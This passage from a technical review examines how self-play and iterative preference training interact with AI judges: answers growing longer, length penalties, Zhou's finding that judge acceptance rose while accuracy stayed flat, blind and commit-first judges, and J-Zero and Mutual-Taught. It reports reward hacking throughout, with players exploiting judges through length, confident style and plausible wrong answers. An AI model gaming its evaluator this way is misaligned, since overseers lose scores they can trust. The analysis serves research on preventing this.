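Answers can also grow by very different amounts under the same frozen referee. With PairRM, Mistral's answers grew by 29% over three rounds of SPPO, 31% with DPO and 65% with IPO. The company Snorkel also ran three rounds of DPO with the same player, referee and prompts, and its model's answers grew by 63%, to an average of 2,736 characters. The two DPO runs therefore differed more from each other than the first did from the SPPO run, presumably because of their training settings.

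Even the number of answers used to estimate win probabilities can affect answer length. When Wu and colleagues used two answers instead of five in SPPO, Mistral's answers after three rounds averaged 1,961 characters, down from 2,163. The length-controlled win rate was almost unchanged (28.26% compared with 28.53%), but the raw win rate was nearly 3 points lower.

The starting model probably matters too. Under SPPO, Llama-3-8B's answers grew by only 9%, but they were already longer than Mistral's at the start. Llama 2 70B began with much shorter answers, so it may have had more useful detail to add.

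The closest comparison uses Llama-3-8B. After three rounds, its answers averaged 2,066 characters when frozen PairRM was the judge and 1,967 when the model judged its own answers. Wu and colleagues describe this self-rewarding baseline as having length control, but according to their appendix, they left the main length rule off until round four. In round one, their only length control was to drop pairs whose chosen answer was longer than 2,500 characters. The self-judge therefore caused almost no growth in rounds two and three, even with the main rule off.

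This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the referee, because the two runs also used different prompts and losses.

### Choosing short winners and long losers

Meta-Rewarding limits growth when it selects the training pairs. If S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest average scores for a prompt, a parameter ρ between 0 and 1 defines two bands:

top band: from (1 − ρ) S_max + ρ S_min to S_max

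bottom band: from S_min to (1 − ρ) S_min + ρ S_max

The rule treats answers within a band as equally good. It chooses the shortest answer in the top band and rejects the longest in the bottom band.

For example, suppose the scores for a prompt run from 3.0 to 4.6 and ρ is 0.25. The top band is 4.2–4.6 and the bottom band is 3.0–3.4. Suppose also that these four answers fall within the bands:

| Score | Length (characters) | With ρ = 0 | With ρ = 0.25 |
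|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 2,900 | Chosen | – |
| 4.3 | 2,000 | – | Chosen |
| 3.3 | 2,400 | – | Rejected |
| 3.0 | 1,500 | Rejected | – |

With the rule, the chosen answer is 400 characters shorter than the rejected one instead of 1,400 characters longer. The difference in score also falls from 1.6 to 1.0, so the pair gives a weaker signal about quality.

In the first round of Meta-Rewarding, Wu and colleagues set ρ to 0 and used the same 2,500-character filter. They raised ρ to 0.32 for the next two rounds and to 0.4 for the last. They also limited the chosen judgements to 1,100 characters in round one and 1,000 in round two.

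To test the rule, they repeated only the fourth round with different values of ρ:

| Method | ρ | Length | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, after round 3 | – | 1,967 | 34.87 | 34.59 |
| Self-rewarding, round 4 | 0 | 2,063 | 34.68 | 36.11 |
| Self-rewarding, round 4 | 0.1 | 2,005 | 35.49 | 35.37 |
| Self-rewarding, round 4 | 0.3 | 1,806 | 35.83 | 31.95 |
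| Meta-Rewarding, after round 3 | – | 2,064 | 35.45 | 37.24 |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 4 | 0 | 2,212 | – | – |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 4 | 0.3 | 2,127 | – | – |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 4 | 0.35 | 2,067 | – | – |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 4 | 0.4 | 2,003 | 39.44 | 39.45 |

Switching the rule off made answers 5% longer in one round of self-rewarding and 7% longer in one round of Meta-Rewarding. Wu and colleagues call the resulting models excessively verbose. That seems too strong for one round, though 7% a round would compound to 31% over four. Without the rule, the raw win rate for self-rewarding rose, while the length-controlled win rate fell slightly. The paper gives no win rates for Meta-Rewarding without the rule, so we can't tell how much the rule contributed to Meta-Rewarding's best score.

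Meta-Rewarding also needed a stronger length-control rule than self-rewarding. It took a ρ of about 0.35 to keep answer length steady, whereas self-rewarding's answers were already getting shorter at 0.3. Training the judge may have strengthened its bias towards length, but the players also differed, which could explain the difference.

### Subtracting a penalty for length

DICE changes the scores before it selects a pair. It subtracts a penalty from the implicit reward:

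r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − α |y|

Here |y| is the answer's length in characters. In each round, a search program looks for the α that brings the average lengths of the chosen and rejected answers closest together. In the first round with Zephyr-7B, an α of 0.023 reduced the average difference from 1,031 characters to −21.

The table shows the effect of one round of training on the player's own answers alone. Before this round, the player had a length-controlled win rate of 12.69% and a raw win rate of 10.71%.

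| Penalty α | Length | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,570 | 13.32 | 15.37 |
| 0.023 | 2,109 | 18.88 | 19.31 |
| 0.046 | 876 | 14.40 | 9.08 |

Without the penalty, most of the improvement disappears when the benchmark adjusts for length. Doubling the penalty shortened the answers so much that their quality seems to have suffered, since the length-controlled rate also fell.

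The search set α to zero for DICE's prompted-judge baseline, but this doesn't prove that the judge was unbiased. The judge gave whole-number scores, which often tie, and even a tiny length penalty would break every tie in favour of the shorter answer, which could overcorrect. After one round with this judge, Zephyr's raw win rate had risen by 7.1 points but its length-controlled win rate by only 2.7.

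Length-regularised DPO puts the penalty in the loss instead. Ryan Park and colleagues introduced it in 2024 by subtracting α|y| from the reward in RLHF's objective and repeating the derivation of DPO. The result is

loss = −log σ( Δ + α ( |chosen| − |rejected| ) )

where Δ is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's, and length is in tokens. If the chosen answer is longer, the loss attributes part of its win to length and the player learns less from the pair. With α = 0.02 and a chosen answer 100 tokens longer, the pair's initial weight falls from 0.50 to 0.12. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.88.

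*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* applied this loss in every round. After the final round, answers averaged 2,045 characters, compared with about 5,600 without the penalty. The penalty raised the length-controlled win rate from 45.5% to 50.5% and lowered the raw rate from 57.6% to 50.3%. (The paper's text gives 12% as the length-controlled rate without the penalty, but 12 points is the gap between the raw and length-controlled rates.) Starling had failed to improve the player in Meta-Rewarding's one-round test. Here, with a different player, it was evidently useful once the loss corrected for length.

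The DICE paper compared the two kinds of penalty on Zephyr. Length-regularised DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 16.30% at best, compared with 18.88% for DICE, but the paper tried only two penalty strengths for length-regularised DPO. DICE's penalty didn't prevent a decline in round three, when the length-controlled win rate fell from 20.71% to 14.02% for Zephyr and from 27.55% to 20.61% for Llama-3-8B.

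More recent methods try to correct the referee or adjust the reward during reinforcement learning. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains the reward model so that its scores depend less on length, and reports that this produces better players than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* multiplies each reward by a factor based on the answer's length relative to others in its group, and reports shorter answers with no loss of ability. But a correction can fail on unfamiliar data. In *One Bias After Another*, a correction based on the reward model's internal representations raised the correlation between score and length from 0.37 to 0.44 on a benchmark unlike the data used to fit it.

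### How much of the gain survives length control

The difference between the gains in AlpacaEval 2's raw and length-controlled win rates roughly indicates how much of the improvement depends on length. The table shows both gains, in percentage points, from the original model to the final round.

| Player and method | Rounds | Raw gain | Length-controlled gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Meta-Rewarding | 4 | 16.88 | 16.52 |
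| Llama-3-8B, self-rewarding | 4 | 12.80 | 12.57 |
| Llama-3-8B, SPPO | 3 | 17.28 | 15.85 |
| Mistral-7B, SPPO | 3 | 16.30 | 11.42 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 3 | 8.67 | 5.19 |
| Mistral-7B, IPO | 3 | 7.75 | 2.95 |
| Zephyr-7B, DICE | 2 | 9.45 | 8.02 |
| Llama-3-8B, DICE | 2 | 15.49 | 9.35 |

The first three methods keep nearly all of their gain, and their answers stayed close to 2,000 characters, about the length of GPT-4 Turbo's. Mistral keeps 70% of its gain under SPPO but only 38% under IPO, which lengthened its answers most. Yuan and colleagues published only raw win rates for Llama 2 70B, so nobody can calculate this share for the experiment in which answers lengthened most sharply.

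Another way to control for length is to compare only answers of nearly equal length. *reWordBench* (2025) did this to check a reward model trained to be more robust. Among pairs that differed by at most three tokens, a judge preferred the answers selected or trained with that model 52% to 58% of the time. This method needs no statistical adjustment, but it left only 100 to 250 pairs per test, too few to distinguish 52% from chance.

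Neither approach controls for other features that a referee may overrate, such as a confident tone. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can redirect training pressure towards others. A player whose answers stay the same length may therefore still be learning to exploit its referee.

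## Self-play that raised the judge's score but not accuracy

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a July 2026 preprint, Chenyu Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about its answers to GSM8K problems and compared those verdicts with an answer key that neither the player nor the judge saw. Self-play raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

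These figures come from 1,319 problems kept out of training, and the later figures are averages over three two-round runs. When Zhou continued to five rounds and tested on 128 problems, the acceptance rate levelled off near 90%, and accuracy still did not change measurably.

Zhou deliberately kept the player's accuracy low by turning off its thinking mode and telling it to return only a final answer and a brief record of its working in a structured data format. This left many wrong answers for the judge to accept or reject. When the same model acted as a judge and solved the problems itself, it got 93% of them right.

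### Where the extra acceptances came from

Let a be the player's accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

pass rate = a·t + (1 − a)·f

Before self-play, this was 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716. In the run for which the preprint gives full figures, f rose to 0.906 and t barely changed, so nearly all the newly accepted answers were wrong.

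Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the gap between the judge's score and the truth:

gap = (1 − a)·f − a·(1 − t)

The pass rate f can't exceed 1, so the gap between f and accuracy a can't exceed 1 − a. With accuracy at 20.9%, the limit is 79.1 points, and the gap after self-play was 73.5. Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but it could fail only if a were measured before training and accuracy then fell. The empirical finding is that f rose until the gap was close to the limit.

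Before self-play, the untrained judge accepted 71.6% of answers when 20.9% were correct. Self-play widened this 50.7-point gap by about 23 points.

Zhou proposes a risk score, f × (1 − a), measured before training to predict how badly a loop will inflate the judge's score. The table shows this risk score for four sizes of Qwen3, averaged over three runs and tested on 128 problems. The other figures are in per cent, with the gap in percentage points.

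| Player | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers accepted before | Risk score | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 18.0 | 15.9 | 67.3 | 0.55 | 63.5 |
| 4B | 30.5 | 29.9 | 65.2 | 0.45 | 60.9 |
| 8B | 32.0 | 33.1 | 44.1 | 0.30 | 62.0 |
| 14B | 42.2 | 39.1 | 60.8 | 0.35 | 53.1 |

The 8-billion-parameter model had the strictest judge and the lowest risk score, yet it ended with the second-largest gap, so starting with a strict judge gave little protection.

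Zhou ran the same loop with the answer key as the reward to check whether DPO was causing the inflation. The gap between the judge's score and accuracy moved by less than a point, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdicts. But accuracy rose by only 3 points even with perfect labels. The loop evidently taught little arithmetic under any referee, so the self-judge does not fully explain the flat accuracy.

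### When the gap is smaller

The gap is smaller when the player uses chain of thought, writing out its working before answering. Accuracy then started at 76% to 88%, and the gap after self-play was 8.6 to 12.5 points. On TruthfulQA, where the player was right 89% of the time, the judge ended up slightly too strict.

Low accuracy also occurs without an artificial answer format. Before any training, Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning freely, solved 30% of a set of recent programming problems but overestimated its accuracy by 27.5 points when judging its own answers. On difficult problems from the MATH benchmark, Qwen3-4B solved 64% and the gap was 8.6 points, far below the ceiling of 36. The ceiling keeps the gap small for an accurate player, but a less accurate player's gap can be anywhere below its higher ceiling.

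Results also vary between model families and between random seeds. Llama-3.1-8B, in both roles, accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start and showed less inflation than Qwen3. Zhou ran Gemma 3 12B five times with different random seeds. In three runs the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no change in accuracy, and in the other two the pass rate did not rise. Answers grew longer in the three inflated runs, where the share reaching the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%.

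*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes a similar split in another experiment. Of ten runs against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts, five collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

### Frozen judges, larger judges and other families

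Zhou used frozen copies of the starting models to judge the players' wrong answers before and after self-play. The share they accepted rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion one and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion one. The copies' weights never changed, so the whole rise came from changes in the answers. The wrong answers they accepted after training were shorter on average than those they accepted before, so a length penalty would not have removed them. These later answers were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors.

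Judges that were not used in training also accepted wrong answers. The table shows the percentage of the 4-billion-parameter player's wrong answers, and of its correct answers, that each judge accepted in the run with the smallest effect.

| Judge | Wrong, before | Wrong, after | Correct, before | Correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (self) | 65.1 | 90.6 | 96.4 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 | 94.5 | 93.5 |
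| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4 | 91.8 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 | 75.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8 | 55.2 | 74.9 | 63.8 |

Self-preference can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma accepted about as many of the wrong answers as Qwen3-4B did. Llama was less susceptible. It became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but more than half of that decline came from rejecting more correct answers.

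Requiring judges from three model families to agree helped less than it would have if their errors were independent. All three judges accepted 581 wrong answers, whereas independent errors would have produced about 497 such cases. Zhou argues that all three respond to how plausible an answer looks, so an answer that looks more plausible gains votes from all of them.

Two further experiments used outside judges as referees during training. In one, Llama judged a Qwen player and was in effect a frozen referee, since only the player was learning. The gap after training was 40 points. In the other, the reward required agreement from all three families, and the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in that reward, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%.

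Freezing is therefore not enough to protect a judge of this kind. Zhou did not train one player against a frozen copy of itself and another against an updating copy, so the preprint can't show which schedule inflates the score faster. With an updating copy, training can also raise the reward by making the judge more lenient, as in RecurSE's earlier design. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes this weakness too. Freezing the judge prevents this, but the player can still exploit the judge's existing errors.

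Singh and colleagues found that answers from stronger models can be harder to judge even when no player is training against the judge. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge with no answer key rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

### Judges that answer first

Zhou had much more success changing how the judge reached its verdict. He first told the judge, Qwen3-4B, to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers produced after self-play. He then made it write down its own answer in a fixed form before comparing it with the player's, and accepted the player's answer only if the two matched. The judge could still see the player's answer throughout, but it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers. Both figures come from the 128-problem test.

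A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its acceptance rate for wrong answers therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems:

f ≤ 1 − (judge's accuracy)

The judge solves 93% of problems, so the limit is 7%. The rate of 71.9% is far above that, so the judge that was only told to solve the problem must have been influenced by the player's answer. Zhou calculates that at least 1.2 bits passed from that answer into the judge's solution. This assumes the judge produced a solution, but it may have only scored the player's answer.

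Completely hiding the player's answer from the judge worked equally well. On the full test set, this blind judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers before self-play and 1.0% afterwards, and it accepted 97% of correct answers.

Zhou attributes the improvement to the judge committing to an answer first. But a match also replaced the judge's own score as the rule for accepting an answer. The blind judge may also have had more room to reason. In the Gemma experiments it had 2,048 tokens with reasoning switched on, while the ordinary judge had 256.

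#### As the training reward

Zhou repeated the Qwen3-4B loop three times with the blind judge's verdict as the reward. Over two rounds, that judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the share of wrong answers the ordinary judge accepted on the same test had risen from 65% to 89%. Accuracy again stayed roughly flat.

In three Gemma runs, a separate Qwen3-4B served as the blind judge. It accepted about 0.5% of wrong answers, and its pass rate stayed within one problem of the player's true accuracy. But for one of the three seeds, the score had not inflated under the ordinary judge either, so the blind judge prevented inflation in only two runs.

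In both experiments, the judge could reason and the player could not, so the judge solved most of the problems that the player got wrong. In a normal self-play loop the player would reason too, and a judge with the same weights would be no better at the problems and would probably make many of the same mistakes. Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated errors would weaken the protection.

### How good the judge has to be

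Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, model a judge without an answer key as a hidden solver that approves whatever matches its own answer. Suppose a question has k possible answers, the judge finds the right one with probability c, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the rest. The probability that it scores a correct answer above a wrong one, counting ties as half, is

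½ + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

For a question with four options and a judge that is right 70% of the time, this is 0.8. If the judge is right only 25% of the time, which is chance, it is 0.5 and the verdicts are useless. If the judge makes the same mistake as the player with probability ρ, the formula becomes ½(1 + c − ρ). When a judge that is right 70% of the time repeats the player's mistake every time it errs, ρ is 0.3 and the value falls to 0.7.

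Comparisons with human grading show the same dependence on the judge's own ability. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 1,200 answers to questions on finance, mathematics and reasoning, then asked models which of two answers was correct. They measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o, given its own answer as the reference, scored 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others. It scored 0.30 on the questions it had got wrong when it had no reference, so consulting its own wrong answers made it a worse judge. A human-written reference raised its score on those questions to 0.83.

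In Zhou's programming test, which involved no training, the judge picked the best of 16 attempts. Having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap from 37.8 points to 22.7 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 58.8 to 63.7 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the method directly with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small Python tasks, and a search repeatedly kept the two that scored best on visible tests and Claude Opus 4.8's verdict. Each run produced 96 solutions, which Gozel also checked with hidden tests. On a task about merging intervals, 90 solutions in one run and 93 in another scored highly but failed the hidden tests. When the judge committed to a solution first, neither run produced any such solutions.

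On a duration-parsing task, the same change increased the number of high-scoring failures from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution was wrong, and in one run the search settled on solutions that passed exactly the same share of hidden tests as the judge's.

Luck may have helped on the interval task as well. Opus 4.8 solved it in only one of three separate attempts, and the method fixes one solution for the whole run, so a wrong solution would have skewed every comparison. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it all three times, and even as an ordinary judge it let through only 4 high-scoring failures. Gozel recommends testing a judge on the tasks before using it, which cost pennies here. The study is small and involved no training, and its author is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

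### What longer training might do

No one seems to have independently repeated Zhou's training runs, but other loops have produced the same divergence between score and accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a player with a reward based on a model's answers to questions about the player's solutions. Accuracy rose strongly, then collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. Including known answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

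Two rounds may be too few to reveal a similar problem with judges that answer first. If the judge shares the player's weights, the player is rewarded for agreeing with itself. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) studied a similar reward, the kind of majority vote used in TTRL. Training on it improved the player at first, but eventually the player gave almost the same final answer to every problem. In a small model, Ding's *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) found that this collapse grows with the number of training problems, and Zhou used only 128 per round.

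Freezing should help more with a judge that solves the problems blind than with an ordinary judge, because the player can't change the frozen judge's answers and so the two can't drift together towards one stock reply. Zhou's Gemma runs used this arrangement, with a Qwen judge that did not learn from the player. The player could still learn the judge's fixed mistakes, as the search did in Gozel's duration task.

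## A frozen and a retrained judge compared in one system (J-Zero)

*J-Zero* (August 2026) compares two training runs of the same player, one with a frozen judge and one with a judge retrained after every round. The judge is a reward model. The player with the retrained judge finished 1.7 points ahead on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points ahead on open-ended ones.

### The fixed-judge design behind it

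J-Zero builds on a method in which a language model writes its own training tasks. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write tasks as the *challenger* and answer them as the *solver*. A frozen reward model scored the answers. The solver learned to raise the scores and the challenger learned to lower them, so the tasks became harder as the answers improved.

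With one weak reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when code didn't help. Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model with 3 billion parameters, was much more reliable. Kuba and colleagues also added a second score from the starting model, which graded each task and answer against seven yes-or-no criteria. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely without producing nonsense.

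The gains were modest. GPT-4o compared the trained player's answers with the starting model's, and the trained player won 40.6% of the time. An unchanged model would have won about 33%, because ties count as a third outcome. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of prompts did about as well, at 40.9%, and adding self-play afterwards raised this to 43.1%. Kuba and colleagues expected the quality of the reward model's judgement to limit how far such a player could improve.

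### One round of J-Zero

J-Zero gives the challenger and the solver separate copies of the same pretrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base in the main comparison. The solver is the player. The judge is the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2. Each round has three stages:

1. The challenger trains for 5 steps. Its reward for a task is one minus the judge's average score for the player's answers, with a deduction if the task resembles others in the batch.
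2. The challenger writes a larger pool of tasks, and the training program keeps those on which the judge's scores vary most from answer to answer. The player trains on them for 15 steps of reinforcement learning, with the judge's score as the reward.
3. The judge trains for 8 steps on new preference pairs.

The judge stays fixed while the player trains, so it is a refreshed referee, updated on a very short schedule. The researchers left out stage three for the frozen-judge run. Freezing the judge affects more than the player's rewards, because the judge's scores also determine which tasks the challenger learns to write and which ones the player sees.

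### Labels whose order is known in advance

To keep the judge from reinforcing its own errors, J-Zero decides which answer is better from how the models produced it. There are two kinds of pair:

- **Player over challenger.** Both models answer the same task, and the player's answer counts as better. The player has practised answering tasks, while the challenger has only practised writing hard ones.
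- **Decomposed over one-shot.** The challenger divides a task into three to five subtasks, the player answers each one, and the challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the player's direct answer.

For example, the challenger split a request to plan a family's week in Paris into subtasks: travel from New York, hotels, daily activities, restaurants and the layout of the itinerary. Pairs of this kind are meant to expose the judge to answers slightly better than the player can yet write in one attempt. The judge learns from about 512 pairs per round, half of each kind.

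The judge can still influence these labels indirectly, even though they do not come from its scores. Suppose the judge overrates a confident tone. The player learns to sound confident because that raises its reward, while the challenger gets no such reward for its answers. Training the judge on the player-over-challenger labels then reinforces its preference for confident answers. The decomposed pairs carry less of this risk because both answers include the player's writing.

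Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, use an order known in advance to train the player directly, with no judge at all. A second model, the proposer, writes a task and a hint. The player answers once with the hint and once without it, and DPO trains the player to prefer the hinted answer when it sees only the task. The proposer's reward is mainly

δ = average over tokens of [ log π(token | task) − log π(token | task, hint) ]

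measured on the answer written without the hint. It is high when the hint makes that answer much less probable, which suggests that the task was hard and the hint informative. Before DPO, the program discards the half of the pairs with the highest δ, partly because a hint with a very large effect may simply have given the answer away. It also drops pairs in which the hinted answer is more than 2.5 times as long as the other.

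Over two rounds, G-Zero's average across seven scores rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Huang and colleagues prove a performance guarantee for an idealised version, but the guarantee depends on the hinted answers being better most of the time.

### Results over ten rounds

The table shows the J-Zero paper's results for Qwen3-4B-Base. The checkable average covers mathematics, general reasoning and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. The open-ended average covers AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and a creative-writing test. R-Zero, an earlier method, rewards the player for agreeing with the majority of its own answers.

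| | Checkable | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero, frozen 8B judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero, 8B judge retrained on player-over-challenger pairs | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| J-Zero, 8B judge retrained on decomposed pairs | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| J-Zero, 8B judge retrained on both | 54.38 | 20.81 |
| J-Zero, frozen 3B judge | 52.06 | 19.58 |
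| J-Zero, 3B judge retrained on both | 52.62 | 22.33 |

With the frozen 8-billion-parameter judge, the player achieved 82% of the total gain on checkable tasks and 60% of the gain on open-ended ones. The two runs stayed close for three rounds. The player with the frozen judge then levelled off, while the player with the retrained judge improved in both averages every round through the tenth, when training ended. The round numbers are not comparable with SPPO's because these rounds are much shorter, with only 15 player updates each, whereas SPPO used about 20,000 prompts per round.

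The judge also improved, from 92.61 to 93.95 on RM-Bench. Most of the gain came from hard pairs, in which the better answer has a plainer style than the worse one. Accuracy on these rose from 85.08% to 89.85%, which removes about a third of the errors. On easy pairs, in which the better answer also looks more polished, accuracy fell from 97.40% to 96.66%. This is good evidence that the judge did not simply absorb the player's style, because if the loop had mainly taught it to favour polish, its accuracy should have fallen most on the hard pairs.

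### Why the runs separated after round three

The researchers argue that the split arose because, after round three, the frozen judge could no longer distinguish the player's better answers from its worse ones.

J-Zero's own check of the labels suggests another possibility. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the two answers in every judge-training pair, in both orders, with ties excluded. The player's answer beat the challenger's 87.9% of the time in round one, but this share fell to about 66% as the tasks became harder for both models. The decomposed answer won only 21.1% of the time in round one, so the judge was learning to prefer the worse answer in about four fifths of those pairs. The decomposed answers did not win a majority until round four, and later won 70% to 80%.

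With equal numbers of each kind, only about 55% of the first round's labels were correct, barely better than chance, so retraining could hardly have helped much at that stage. The two runs may have separated after round three partly because the labels had become useful by then. This doesn't explain why the frozen-judge run levelled off, but we can't conclude from the timing alone that the player had reached the judge's limit. Measuring the frozen judge's accuracy on the player's answers from every round would test that directly.

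The smaller judge's results make the ceiling explanation harder to accept. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, measured the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model at 80.0 on RM-Bench, more than 12 points below the starting score of the 8-billion-parameter judge. If a judge's ability to tell answers apart set the limit, the player with the smaller frozen judge should have stopped at a lower level. Instead, it finished 3.2 points above the player with the larger frozen judge on open-ended tasks. Switching to the smaller frozen judge therefore helped nearly as much as retraining the larger one throughout.

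### How much weight the comparison can bear

The J-Zero paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. Retraining the judge helped in both domains and with both judge sizes, so luck is a less likely explanation, but the smallest of the four differences is only 0.56 points. Zhou's runs with Gemma show how much the random seed alone can matter.

The stopping rule adds some uncertainty. The researchers ended a run when either average fell and kept the last checkpoint before the fall. They chose it using the same benchmarks they report, and a chance dip could have ended a run too early.

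J-Zero needs no outside data inside the loop, but its judge had already learned from a large collection of preferences curated by people and AI models. That starting point is valuable, since even with the frozen judge, J-Zero beat G-Zero, which uses no reward model, by more than 5 points in both domains. The experiment shows that a loop can extend a good outside judge for a while, but it doesn't show whether a loop could build one from scratch.

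The players were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and those without instruction tuning gained the most. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 44.13 to 46.02 on checkable tasks but only from 16.97 to 17.32 on open-ended ones. Much of the Qwen player's open-ended gain may therefore have come from learning to answer like an assistant. The researchers compared frozen and retrained judges only with the 4-billion-parameter player, so it is unclear whether retraining the judge would help an instruction-tuned player.

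About two thirds of that player's open-ended gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where its length-controlled win rate rose from 6.22% to 28.56%. The length control rules out the simplest explanation for the rise, that longer answers won more often. But retraining could still have taught the judge to reward longer answers, since decomposed answers are likely to be longer than one-shot ones. The paper doesn't report answer lengths.

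Other language models gave all the open-ended scores. Qwen3.6-27B judged AlpacaEval 2 and part of Arena-Hard, and Gemma 4 31B judged creative writing. A preference for answers from the Qwen family could explain some of the gap between the two runs if it grew stronger as the player's style changed, but not if it stayed constant, because it would then affect both runs equally. Human ratings of the two final players would help test this.

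### Preferring newer answers to older ones (Mutual-Taught)

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (ACL 2025) also trains a reward model on pairs whose order is known in advance. When it compares successive players, it counts the newer player's answer as better. The player is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the reward model also has 8 billion parameters. The researchers used two thirds of UltraFeedback's prompts to train the player and the rest for the reward model. The main baseline, iterative DPO with the original reward model frozen, used all the prompts for the player. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.

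| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, length-controlled win rate (%) | 23.1 | 33.6 | 43.4 | 47.2 |
| Frozen, answer length (characters) | 1,899 | 1,989 | 1,961 | 1,930 |
| Mutual-Taught, length-controlled win rate (%) | 23.1 | 38.4 | 54.1 | – |
| Mutual-Taught, answer length (characters) | 1,899 | 1,943 | 2,177 | – |

Mutual-Taught finished 6.9 points ahead of the baseline, but it already led by 4.8 points after round one, before the reward model had changed. Other differences must explain that early lead. For instance, the researchers gave the baseline a lower learning rate because its last round had gone badly with a higher one. In round two, Mutual-Taught gained 15.7 points and the baseline 9.8, so the updated reward model probably helped, though less than the final scores suggest. Mutual-Taught's answers also grew 12% longer in that round, while the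 baseline's became slightly shorter.

A separate test better isolates the reward model's effect. The researchers ran one round of DPO on a different player, Mistral-7B-Instruct, with a frozen reward model from each stage of Mutual-Taught. The length-controlled win rate was 42.0% with the original reward model, 45.5% after one update and 46.8% after two. Retraining had therefore made the referee better in general, not just for the player it had learned from.

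The source of the labels also mattered. When the researchers retrained the reward model only on pairs labelled by the original reward model, the Llama player's win rate was 6.3 points lower, about level with the frozen baseline. Comparing successive players evidently added information that the reward model lacked. The updated reward model's RewardBench average rose from 84.7 to 87.0, with the whole net gain coming from reasoning questions. The player's score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, fell from 75.21% to 70.67%.

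The assumption that newer answers are better fails once training starts to harm the player, so the researchers use two safeguards. They discard a pair if the current reward model scores the newer answer much lower than the older one, and they stop training if the reward model prefers the new player's answers less than 60% of the time.

The researchers tested the stopping rule by spreading the player's prompts over four rounds. The length-controlled win rate reached 44.9% in round three and fell to 40.3% in round four. The reward model still scored the worse player's answers higher 57.7% of the time, so the loop stopped only because the threshold was set well above 50%. With a threshold of 50%, the next update would have trained the reward model to favor the worse player's answers.

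### A reward model trained on its own scores (SAVE)

In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (May 2026), Wang and colleagues introduce SAVE, a method that trains a reward model on the player's latest answers, using only the reward model's own scores as labels. It adds no new information about which answers are better, unlike methods that retrain a referee on checked or human-labelled answers. They start from the same 3-billion-parameter Skywork model as Kuba and colleagues.

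SAVE gives the reward model a second output, the *value anchor*, which predicts the average score of the player's answers to a prompt. The player writes 16 answers to each prompt, and training raises scores above the anchor and lowers scores below it. At first, training excludes answers that score within about 1.1 points of the anchor, but this margin shrinks to zero by halfway through training.

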